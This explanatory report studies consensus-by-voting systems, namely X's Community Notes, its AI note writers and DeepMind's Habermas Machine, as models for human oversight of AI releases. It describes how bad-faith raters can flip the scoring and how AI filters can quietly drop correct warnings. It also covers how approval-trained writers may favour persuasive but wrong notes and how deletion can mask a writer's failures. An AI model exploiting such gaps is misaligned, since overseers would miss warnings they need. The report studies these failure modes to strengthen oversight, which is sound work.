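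They report four error rates. To see how these differ, suppose that 100 of 1,000 notes are helpful, and that the software publishes 60 of the helpful notes and 90 of the others.

| Error rate | What it measures | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Share of helpful notes that the software does not publish | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Pollution | Share of published notes that are unhelpful | 90 of 150 (60%) |
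| Infiltration | Share of unhelpful notes that the software publishes | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Waste | Share of unpublished notes that are helpful | 40 of 850 (5%) |

The last two rows alone make the system look as if it worked well. The simulations had a similar pattern, with infiltration and waste rarely above 20% and the other two much higher.

The formula works well when it has enough data. In a small test where 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, it suppressed 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. With ratings as sparse as those on X, both error rates rose to between 30% and 40%, even though the raters were honest and not polarised. Many of these errors were probably near misses, since the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ideal selection.

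Strong political leanings among honest raters made some errors more common. When the raters were polarised, the software held back more than 40% of the helpful notes, though less of what it published was unhelpful. When the notes themselves were highly polarised, almost 80% of the published ones were unhelpful, probably because hardly any were balanced enough to deserve publication, so a few mistakes could outnumber the correct choices. Both error rates also rose when raters mostly rated notes from their own side, and fell when they mostly rated notes from the other side. A company that used bridging could apply this last result by assigning findings to testers instead of letting them choose.

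Truong and colleagues then added raters who act in bad faith. These raters judge poor notes honestly but reverse their ratings on notes good enough to publish. When about 12% of raters did this every time, even without coordinating, the software published only unhelpful notes. The failure was sudden because of how the software filters out unreliable raters. Below about 10%, the filter caught most of the bad-faith raters because they disagreed with the final results. At about 12%, they had shifted the results so far that they no longer looked unreliable.

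Suppressing only the notes that leaned one way took coordination and more raters, about 20% of the total. The software then published about 1% of the targeted notes instead of 20%, while the other side's notes appeared as before. A smaller group, as few as about 5% of raters in the worst case, could do this if the honest raters were polarised or chose notes by political side. An auditor could look for a sudden fall in one side's publication rate, but the attack also makes the software worse at identifying which side a note is on.

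All these percentages come from simulated people, not X users. The simulation represented every bias as a position on a single line and assumed that bad raters always knew which notes were helpful, which real saboteurs would not. It favoured the formula in other ways because Truong and colleagues built it on the formula's own assumptions, and they call it the most basic test that the system should pass. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, used X's past ratings and found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. X has deployed mitigations against such attacks.

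On X, 12% would mean about 138,000 of the 1.15 million people in the data, so the figure is not a forecast for X. It is more worrying for a company's internal panel. Among 1,000 overseers, it would mean 120 people, and a company about to launch a product could easily have that many employees who want the launch to go ahead.

### True notes that never appear

Honest raters can also keep a true note from appearing. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X claimed that a late update had added 24,000 votes, none of them for the candidate Spencer Pratt. The claim was false and easy to check. DiResta (2026) reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that users wrote about fifty notes to correct it, and none reached consensus.

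The formula was working as its designers intended. If only one side accepts an accurate correction, the correction is rated like note A in the example. A slanted note that only its own side likes gets the same ratings, so the formula cannot distinguish the two. The formula measures agreement, which is good evidence of truth only when both sides are willing to accept the facts.

Counts from elections suggest that this happens often. NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sources, examined a sample of posts on X that repeated 27 viral claims about the US midterm elections of November 2026, all of which it had judged false. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that 13 of the posts carried notes and 93.1% did not, which implies a sample of 188 or 189. The 93.1% is a share of posts, as the text of IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's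 X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) makes clear, although some headlines presented it as a share of claims. Of the 27 claims, 23 went unflagged. Four of the false claims came from X's owner, Elon Musk, and none of those had a note.

NewsGuard's method limits what can be concluded from the figure. NewsGuard started from viral falsehoods, so it measured how often notes were missing where readers needed them, not how accurate notes are in general. A claim that appeared in many posts counted many times. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) points out that the news agency AFP, whose dispatch spread the figure, did not give the sample size, the dates or the method of calculation. Most importantly, the count does not separate posts for which nobody had written a note from posts with notes that raters could not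 agree on.

Before the 2024 election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that tracks online speech, examined 283 misleading election posts (Fortune, 2024). For 209 of them (74%), accurate notes had been written but were not displayed because they had not gained the necessary agreement. Truong and colleagues cite evidence that people whose notes never appear are less likely to continue writing them, and that the share of writers still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024.

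Meta may have similar difficulties. Mantzarlis (2026) reviewed Meta's notes during the midterms in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* and concluded that amateurs behave differently from professional fact-checkers. In September 2026, Meta began testing its system in 16 Latin American countries. Its Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, has said that Community Notes is not an adequate replacement for fact-checking.

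This failure applies to AI oversight more directly than the simulated percentages do. Suppose testers can post warnings about a new model, and managers see only the warnings that pass a bridging test. If the testers who are optimistic about the model keep rejecting a correct warning, the managers will never see it and may conclude that nobody found a problem. Bridging is better suited to choosing rules that people with different values can accept than to raising alarms. The formula still records the split, because a warning with many ratings and a large f_n divides the testers. The company could send every such warning to a specialist instead of leaving it at "Needs More Ratings".

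### What notes do once they appear

The argument for a demanding test is that the notes that pass it reduce the spread of misleading posts. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, studied posts on X from October 2022 to June 2024. They matched posts that received a visible note with similar posts that did not, and compared how reposts changed when the note appeared. On average, a note cut later reposts by 62%. Users also deleted 17.3% of posts with visible notes, compared with 9.8% of the others.

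But the notes arrived late. The median delay between a post and its visible note was 18.1 hours, while posts that received notes had on average collected half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours. According to EconoTimes's summary of a later version of the study, published in *Nature Communications*, notes reduced total engagement across the system by an estimated 14.9%, far less than they reduced later reposts. Notes also had less effect on political posts and on posts from high-profile accounts.

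People also seem to trust the notes. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants, whatever their politics, found notes more trustworthy than simple labels such as "Checked by fact-checkers". Unlike those labels, notes give reasons, so participants may have trusted them because of the explanations rather than the way the software selected the notes. However, misleading posts attract angrier replies once a note appears on them.

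When the 2024 count came out, X's vice president of product defended the high threshold, saying that it keeps notes trusted across perspectives and that thousands of notes on political posts had met it (RNZ, 2024). DiResta has supported the idea since 2022 and thinks crowd corrections can have a legitimacy that professional fact-checks lack, but warns in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that consensus has its limits.

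ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) describes a "paradox of consensus" in which showing notes more often might erode the trust that makes them effective, so the system may be unable both to deal with controversial posts and to remain broadly trusted. This is plausible, but the evidence that people trust notes more than bare labels does not show how much lowering the threshold for showing notes would reduce trust. X could find out by showing a random sample of users notes that narrowly missed the threshold, then measuring trust among users with opposing views.

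## AI writers in Community Notes

Human contributors to Community Notes still rate every note before the public sees it, but they no longer write most of the notes that appear. In June 2026 a single AI system, X's Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes that X displayed, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). All six authors work on Community Notes, so they are evaluating their own system. A company could oversee an AI model the same way, with software drafting warnings or rules and people voting on them.

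### Machines write, people rate

The design comes from a 2025 proposal by academics and Community Notes staff. People and language models would both add notes to one pool, but only people would rate them. The ratings would decide which notes appear, as before, and would also train the models to write better ones, a method called reinforcement learning from community feedback. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding some of its outputs over others. Chatbot makers often base the reward on the preferences of raters they hire. Here it would come from volunteers with opposing views, so a model would learn to write notes that both sides accept.

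The proposal also described risks. A model trained on raters' approval learns to write notes that raters approve of, and they can approve a polished, persuasive note that is wrong. Models can also write far more notes than the volunteer raters have time to read. To save raters time, the proposal suggested screening software that would group near-identical notes and show a small, varied selection. The software would then determine which notes people vote on.

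An earlier method, Supernotes, gave AI a smaller role. It combined several proposed notes on the same post into one better note, and its developers tested it on recruited participants, not on X. People still chose the subjects because Supernotes started from notes they had already written, whereas the system X built starts from the post.

### Getting a draft in front of raters

X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Developers connect their programs through the AI Note Writer API, an interface for fetching posts, submitting notes and reading the results. Raters see these notes labelled as AI-written.

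A new writer must first pass three automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and a classifier must rate at least 98% as free of abuse. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model that X trained on past ratings to predict whether people will find that a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that X has displayed, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile. Of 65 accounts that started this process, 32 later published notes for rating. Among the rest, only five failed the ClaimOpinion check, and most of the others either dropped out before submitting 50 notes or passed and then published nothing.

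The quota is a stronger filter. It depends on the writer's hit rate, which is the number of its recent notes rated helpful, minus the number rated not helpful, divided by all its recent notes. Miller and colleagues publish the formula, which gives these daily limits:

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% | 500 |

An AI writer whose hit rate doubles from 10% to 20% may submit ten times as many notes, and if it keeps up that rate, about twenty times as many will succeed. Other rules limit sudden growth and cut a writer to two notes a day if raters reject eight of its last ten decided notes. No such formula applies to human writers, whose average hit rate is 1.4% on notes with enough ratings to count. An AI writer with that rate could submit five notes a day.

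Judging AI writers by their hit rate rewards them for predicting what raters will agree on. An accurate note lowers a writer's hit rate if raters split on it. X displayed none of the fifty correct notes about the Los Angeles vote count, so an AI writer that had submitted them would have used part of its quota on notes that lowered its hit rate.

AI writers are also limited to posts from four feeds, which X fills according to how strongly users have signalled that a post is misleading. The smallest has about 430 posts a day, each with several requests for a note. The largest has about 24,400, and a post can enter it because a single user asked X's chatbot, Grok, whether it was true. A writer gets access to the largest feed only when, over 90 days, its helpful notes outnumber its unhelpful ones by at least 100. Access lets the writer reach posts sooner, since half the posts in the largest feed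 are less than about three hours old, while the typical post in the smallest is ten hours old.

### How the Community Writer chooses and filters

The Community Writer predicts the vote at almost every step. First, the Notable Post Model estimates whether a post will get a displayed note, using its text, its author's history and how people have reacted to it. Two versions of Grok then research the post and write up to three drafts each. X trained one version, CN Grok, on Community Notes data about what people had found helpful, so some learning from community feedback is already in use. ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each version.

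The system then uses other models, which X calls rejectors, to filter out drafts that seem likely to fail. One predicts whether raters will find the note helpful. Another compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures, and a third checks screenshots of the sources against the images in the post. If the draft passes, the system submits it and checks the ratings every 60 seconds. A deletion model can withdraw the note after as few as three ratings if it looks unlikely to succeed.

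The figures for the largest feed from 2 to 29 June 2026 show how much of the selection happens before anyone votes:

| Stage | Posts remaining | Who made the cut |
|---|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 | X's rules, using signals from users |
| Worth trying | 116,649 | Notable Post Model |
| Draft written | 76,787 | Grok |
| Note submitted | 8,981 | Rejectors |
| Note displayed | 946 | Human raters |

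Across all the feeds and the queues for second attempts, the system drafted notes about 240,000 times and submitted about 40,000, of which about 3,600 were displayed. Software therefore discarded roughly 200,000 attempts before any contributor saw them.

Filtering makes sense because ratings are scarce. More than half of the notes stuck at "Needs More Ratings" have fewer than the ten they effectively need. The Community Writer produced 52% of displayed notes while using 22% of contributors' ratings. But the filters can repeat the raters' failures. The Notable Post Model was trained on whether posts had received a displayed note, so a false post on which raters could never agree looks the same in its training data as a post that needed no correction. On the largest feed, the model also drops about a quarter of the posts on which people wrote successful notes.

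### Whether AI writes better notes

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested an AI writer that X did not build. They ran it on the live platform from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and wrote the note. The program skipped 36% of the posts it retrieved, mostly because readers were unlikely to find them misleading. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and the two sets together received 108,169 ratings.

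X displayed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones. This comparison is unfair to the AI writers because they received a post through the API only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write immediately. On posts with both kinds of notes, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and the median human note had 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note. The scoring formula penalizes large values, which keeps scores low for notes with few ratings, so a late note can be as good as an earlier one and still not appear.

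Li and Bakker therefore compared individual ratings, on the scoring formula's scale from 0 to 1. They grouped raters by the political position that the formula infers for them, and allowed for the fact that some raters are more generous than others. Their estimates give the AI notes these advantages:

| Raters | Average advantage of AI notes |
|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.095 |
| Centre | 0.098 |
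| Right-leaning | 0.012 |

The paper concludes that AI notes got better ratings across the political spectrum. The averages all favour AI notes, but the advantage on the right is tiny. When the analysis treats political position as continuous, the advantage falls to zero at about +0.55 and becomes negative beyond that. This is a problem for a bridging system, where extra approval from the left and centre does little to help a note that the right dislikes.

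Another comparison used only people who had rated every note on a post, which removes much of the effect of timing. The AI notes had an average score of 0.21, significantly higher than the human notes' 0.18, but the share of notes that would have appeared did not differ significantly. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8% of cases and the human note in 13.2%. The AI, a cheap model from 2025, therefore wrote slightly better notes than the people it competed with.

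*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a larger study published in June 2026 by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, found a much bigger gap between AI and human notes. It covered 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts over seven months. X displayed 18.0% of them and 8.9% of human notes. Among notes on which raters reached a verdict, 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones were judged helpful. But these figures compare notes on different posts. AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, while people write about anything, including cryptocurrency spam, and sometimes write to say that a post is not misleading. Li and Bakker's study is better evidence about the quality of the writing because it compares notes on the same posts.

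The success rate among decided notes will also become less useful as deletion becomes more common, because a writer that withdraws its weakest notes before raters reject them will have few rejections on its record. Miller and colleagues therefore count deleted notes as low-quality outcomes, and anyone auditing such a system should do the same.

Both outside studies found that AI writers sometimes produce notes that aren't needed. In Li and Bakker's data, raters with reservations about a note said it was not needed in 36.6% of cases for AI notes and 25.7% for human ones. The AI often took a joke or an opinion literally and corrected it. R Street Institute gives the example of an AI note that correctly identified where a meme character came from, though the post was only a joke.

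None of these studies systematically checked whether the notes were true. The closest evidence comes from a tag that raters can choose when they think a note is incorrect. Li and Bakker found no significant difference in how often raters used it for AI and human notes. That is mildly reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but not about persuasive ones, since raters would not tag a false note that had convinced them.

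### Who runs the writers

A small minority wrote much of Community Notes even before AI arrived. In 2024, the most active 1% of authors wrote almost a third of helpful notes and the top 7.5% wrote half, according to *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* from Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. The AI share then grew quickly, from an average of 11% of helpful notes in December 2025 to about 18% in early January, according to Indicator's *@Grok is this true*. Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Its public tracker, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, which also counts notes that AI drafts and people revise, put the AI share at 58.84% on 5 May.

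For months, until X's engineers published their paper and code in the autumn, outsiders did not know who ran the largest accounts. Indicator had described the people behind the AI writers as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, and R Street Institute had warned in June that a few unknown operators could introduce a consistent slant. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, written with Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator, reported that X itself ran the dominant writers. In September, its six accounts contributed more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all notes rated helpful. Community Notes began as a way to take decisions about misinformation away from the company, but DiResta argues that X has now taken much of that power back.

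Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer follows the same rules as everyone else. It runs outside the company's internal systems, uses only the public API, and has to pass the same checks and earn the same quotas. Its code is open for others to use. But DiResta points out that X can use Grok and search its own platform for free, while outsiders have to pay. This gives X an advantage, because posts on X are among the sources that notes cite most. X also prohibits others from using its API or content to train or fine-tune a foundation or frontier model, which seems to prevent a competitor from building its own CN Grok from the same material.

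The quota also does not limit how much one operator can write, because the maximum of 500 notes a day applies to each account. The Community Writer submitted more than 1,400 notes a day in June. Li and Bakker also ran several accounts, so X was not the only operator able to do this, but few volunteers could pay to produce that many notes.

X replies that AI notes add to human ones. Keith Coleman, its vice president of product, told Indicator that people "clearly value notes from AI writers" and cited the growing number on X as evidence. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. Among posts with a displayed note in June 2026, 42% had no note proposed by a human, and 30% had none proposed by an AI.

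Without the AI notes, people might still have corrected some of the posts counted in the 42%. Miller and colleagues suggest that contributors saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. In that case the AI note arrived sooner and saved somebody some work, but it replaced a human note. This could happen often, because the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time when it and another writer both proposed notes on a post.

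If X displayed 100 notes a day before AI writers arrived, its growth figure implies that it displayed 186 a year later. X's six accounts wrote 55% of those, or about 102, which leaves 84 for everyone else, including other AI writers. So the number of human notes displayed seems to have fallen by at least 16% while the total nearly doubled. This is approximate, because the two percentages cover slightly different weeks. AI may not be the only cause, since the number of active human authors was already mostly declining in 2025. R Street Institute found no fall in human submissions up to March 2026, but that was before the Community Writer became dominant. X is right that readers get many more corrections, but probably wrong if it means that human writing has continued unaffected.

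### Where the raters' power stops

The human vote is a check on X. Raters approved only about one in eleven of the notes that the Community Writer submitted in June, and X could not publish a note without their approval, even though it owned the writer. If X wanted its system to defend the company's owner, the notes would still need approval from contributors who dislike him.

But raters can only approve notes that someone submits, and many things besides their votes affect which subjects get one. An operator may choose a speciality. *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* describes a bot to which a journalist gave a narrow political beat. A bot may also lack access to evidence. DiResta, who built an AI writer to correct rumours about the 2026 midterms, found that state and local government websites often block automated visitors, so the bot had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to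 repeat what an election official had already published. A rumour refuted only on an obscure county website may therefore get no AI note, even if raters would approve one.

Raters have little control over wording either, because they can only accept or reject what they are shown. X has tried to change this with Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026. An experienced contributor flags a post, Grok drafts a note, and raters suggest changes that Grok may adopt in a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 19,146 versions written in the first three months, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and rarely adopted subjective judgements about policy. The notes generally improved with revision, and suggestions that challenged a draft's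 main claim helped most.

Even so, X displayed these notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them. The 19,146 versions covered 10,600 posts, so the average post had fewer than two versions, and many drafts can't have been revised at all. Improving a text takes people longer than voting on it, and the system was already short of people's time.

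The same limits would apply if a company used AI to draft warnings about a new model for several hundred testers to rate. Suppose the AI had learned from past votes, and the testers had usually split over warnings about overnight jobs. It would predict another split and discard the next such warning, even if the evidence for it was much stronger. The testers could still reject any warning they were shown, but they would never know that this one had been drafted.

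A company could guard against this by sending raters a random sample of the drafts its filters reject and comparing the ratings with the filters' predictions. This would reveal good drafts that the filters had rejected. If testers really do split on a correct warning, it would still have to go to a specialist. Testers also need to be able to write warnings on any subject without using the drafting system. Community Notes still lets people do this, and in June, 30% of corrected posts had notes only from people writing this way.

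## The Habermas Machine and group statements chosen by predicted votes

The Community Writer predicts raters' votes to decide which notes are worth showing them. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine holds an election among drafts it has written, using a predicted ballot for each member of a group. The winning draft becomes the group statement, usually a paragraph on a divisive political question. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom they credit with the idea that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

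Overseers, too, often have to agree on a text, such as the conditions for releasing a model. The experiments show how well a machine can write a text that people will endorse, which is only part of what overseers need.

### From opinions to a group statement

Groups usually had five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure has six steps:

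1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16 drafts.
4. The Schulze rule, a method of counting ranked votes, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several finalists.
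5. The members rank the finalists themselves, and the same rule picks a winner from their real votes.
6. Each member writes a private critique of the winner. The machine drafts revised statements using the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and the members rank these too. They then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of finalists as four. If each comes from its own set of 16 drafts, the software discards 60 of the 64 before anyone votes.

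The members never talk to one another or read one another's opinions. Professional mediators call this method caucus mediation. The mediator meets each party privately, then proposes something they might all accept.

DeepMind built both models from Chinchilla, one of its older language models. The model that writes the drafts has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on statements that earlier participants had rated highly. The reward model has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on earlier participants' rankings. The training data came from 578 groups discussing 1,630 questions.

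### Why rankings replaced scores

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes an earlier version that used predicted scores instead of rankings. It estimated how strongly each member would agree with a draft, then combined the scores with a welfare function, a formula for how well a group does overall. A utilitarian function averages the scores of all members, while a Rawlsian one, named after the philosopher John Rawls, considers only the least satisfied member. When the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the input, those members were more likely to reject the resulting statement, which showed that the statements depended on what individuals had written.

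In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that adding up scores assumes one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's, and that it rewards exaggeration. Suppose two members score statement X at 5 and Y at 4, while a third scores X at 4 and Y at 5. X wins by 14 points to 13. If the third member exaggerates, scoring X at 1 and Y at 7, Y wins by 15 to 11. In a ranked vote, the third member can only rank Y above X, so X wins by two votes to one.

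The Habermas Machine's reward model does produce a score for each draft, but the system uses the scores only to put the drafts in order. Training fits the scores to people's actual choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons between pairs. If r(s) is the score that a member's opinion gives to statement s, then:

P(the member prefers s to t) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(t) − r(s)))

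Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a member prefers one draft to the other, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Turning the scores into a ranking discards these probabilities, so the ballot doesn't show how certain each predicted preference is. A draft that leads by a hundredth of a point, which is close to a coin toss, ranks above the other just as a draft that leads by five points does.

### Counting nine ballots

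To see how the Schulze rule works and how a wrong prediction can affect the result, suppose the nine reviewers from the release decision have now shared their findings. They are considering three statements: (A) release the model without overnight jobs, (B) release it with stronger monitoring, and (C) delay the release.

| Reviewers | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
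| 2 | C | A | B |

The rule first compares the statements in pairs. A beats B by 6–3, B beats C by 7–2, and C beats A by 5–4. Each statement loses to another, so pairwise majorities alone don't produce a winner.

The Schulze rule resolves this by looking at chains of victories. A chain is as strong as its weakest link, measured by the number of votes on the winning side. A loses to C directly, but A beats B with six votes and B beats C with seven, which makes a chain of strength six from A to C. The rule compares the strongest chains in each direction:

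| Pair | Strongest chain one way | Strongest chain back | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A beats B: 6 | B beats C, C beats A: 5 | A |
| A and C | A beats B, B beats C: 6 | C beats A: 5 | A |
| B and C | B beats C: 7 | C beats A, A beats B: 5 | B |

A is ahead of both rivals and wins. With three statements in a cycle, this amounts to ignoring the narrowest of the three results.

Now suppose the machine predicts the ballots, and two of the first four reviewers wrote at length about monitoring. Because of this, the reward model wrongly predicts B, A, C for them instead of A, B, C. B now beats A by 5–4 and still beats C by 7–2, so B wins outright, although six of the nine reviewers prefer A to B. Even one such mistake would have produced a tie between A and B.

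The reviewers could correct this when they rank the finalists themselves, but only if A or a similar statement has won one of the other simulated elections. If the model wrongly predicts the votes of the same two people every time, the reviewers may never see A.

DeepMind chose the Schulze rule partly because it is independent of clones, meaning that near-identical candidates don't split the vote. Sixteen drafts from one language model will probably include several versions of the same idea. Suppose six of nine reviewers favour a release with limits, but split their first choices evenly among three wordings of it, while the other three reviewers favour a rival statement. If only first choices counted, the rival would win with three votes to each wording's two. The Schulze rule compares statements in pairs, so each wording beats the rival 6–3.

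### How it compared with human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators had training in writing group statements and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred theirs. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time, and also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

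A separate set of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less like one person's opinion than the amateurs' statements. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. Those two qualities matter most when only one reviewer in nine knows something important.

The human mediators were not professionals, and each submitted only one statement per question, whereas the machine chose the best of many drafts. The result therefore doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed, since the machine took seconds and people took several minutes.

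They also ran ablation tests, removing parts of the system to see which mattered. According to the summary by Tessler and colleagues in the 2026 paper, the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. This suggests that choosing well among drafts helps more than having a model that writes better ones. The fine-tuned Chinchilla system also did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was given only instructions. Both models are now old, and current ones might well predict people's preferences without special training.

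Critiques improved the statements further. In three experiments with 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of choices. To test whether people just favoured a text they had put more work into, the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine used only some of them. Participants ranked the revisions that used their critiques higher, so the critiques contained useful information that their first opinions lacked.

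### Whether people changed their minds

Before and after the discussions, participants said how much they agreed with a position on each question. The researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages on the two sides. A group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20 points, a 4–1 split scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

Across the three main experiments, agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides can move the measure by 40 points, so an eight-point rise is equivalent to one person joining the larger side in one of every five discussions. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of rounds and had not moved in 60.3%.

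Agreement did not rise in a further 75 groups, whose members rated one another's written opinions instead of a group statement. The paper's summary describes this as people directly exchanging views without a mediator, but members could not answer objections or ask questions. The experiment shows that group statements raise agreement more than reading individual opinions does, but it did not compare either with a conversation.

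An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds that human mediators won. A good joint statement may therefore bring people together whether a person or an AI writes it.

Most of the 5,734 participants came from an online recruitment platform, and only 200 were a representative sample. The Sortition Foundation, which recruits people for citizens' assemblies, selected those 200 to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions. They endorsed the statements about as strongly as the other participants had, and agreement within their groups rose significantly. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a survey of AI tools for deliberation, incorrectly describes all 5,734 participants as a representative sample.

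Opinions moved in the same direction across groups on five of the nine questions:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is stronger for the first two than for the others. On Brexit, nobody's arguments or statements shifted the overall balance at all.

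The assembly left out the stages in which members usually hear from experts and check facts, and the Habermas Machine does not check facts either. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. For example, if the nine reviewers had used the machine before sharing their findings, it would probably have written a statement in favour of release. It would have received all nine reports, including the three that together show the danger, but its training did not reward it for connecting them.

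### How much weight the minority got

A mediator could raise agreement simply by writing what the majority thinks. To check for this, the researchers placed every opinion and group statement on a scale between "yes" and "no". They used a sentence encoder, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They encoded a sentence in favour, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes", and its opposite, then used the line between the two results as the scale.

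Positions on this scale had a fairly strong correlation (0.64) with people's own ratings of how much they agreed, but accounted for only about 41% of the variation in those ratings. On the scale, 96% of group statements fell between the most extreme opinions in their group.

The researchers then treated each statement's position as a weighted average of its members' positions, with weights that add up to 1:

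statement = w₁ × opinion₁ + w₂ × opinion₂ + … + w₅ × opinion₅

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their members' weights added up to 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised ones. The weight probably rose because the first statement pleases the majority, so the minority has more to criticise, and the revision then takes in its criticisms.

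Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. Among rounds that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32% and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

These results are reassuring about people who hold an unpopular view on a yes-or-no question, but they don't cover a reviewer who votes with everyone else and knows a fact that nobody else does. A statement could exactly match all nine reviewers' positions on the scale from "release" to "don't release" and still omit the finding about overnight jobs. The weights are also averages over many groups, as Chooi and colleagues point out, so the minority in any particular group could get less weight than the average.

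### Whether slanted statements moved opinions

In the citizens' assembly, support rose for fewer prisoners, easier asylum, a higher minimum wage and net zero. A language model with a left-wing slant might push people in those directions, so the mediator may have steered the participants. But support for national pride also rose, which fits that explanation less well.

The researchers therefore calculated how many of the statements shown to each group leaned further towards "agree" than the group's median opinion. If slanted statements were changing people's opinions, groups that saw more of them should have shifted more towards "agree". The estimated effect was positive but not statistically significant (0.11, with a standard error of 0.07). A similar test found no significant link between seeing statements that favoured the majority and shifting towards the majority's view.

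The result does not firmly support Tessler and colleagues' conclusion that bias in the AI did not cause the shifts. With that standard error, the data are compatible with no effect and with one about twice the size of the estimate. The test also measures slant only on the yes-or-no scale, so it can miss a statement that takes a balanced position but presents one side's best argument and the other side's worst. An auditor would have to look for that separately.

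### Three places where fairness can fail

Tessler and colleagues treat three stages as possible sources of unfairness, and these correspond to the parts of an election. Generation produces the candidates, ranking is the voting, and aggregation is the count.

Generation had the least protection, because the original system only prevented the model from proposing exactly the same statement twice and had no mechanism to make the candidates represent the range of views. The 2026 paper suggests that the drafts should, on average, reflect the group's opinions in proportion, while individual drafts lean in different directions to explore possible compromises. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) proposes building fairness into the writing itself. It treats a statement as a series of choices about the next token (a word or part of a word) and uses a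 language model for each member to score the possible continuations. In one version, it searches for the text that is best for the least satisfied member. This gives a dissenter influence over the wording from the start, but only if their model represents them accurately.

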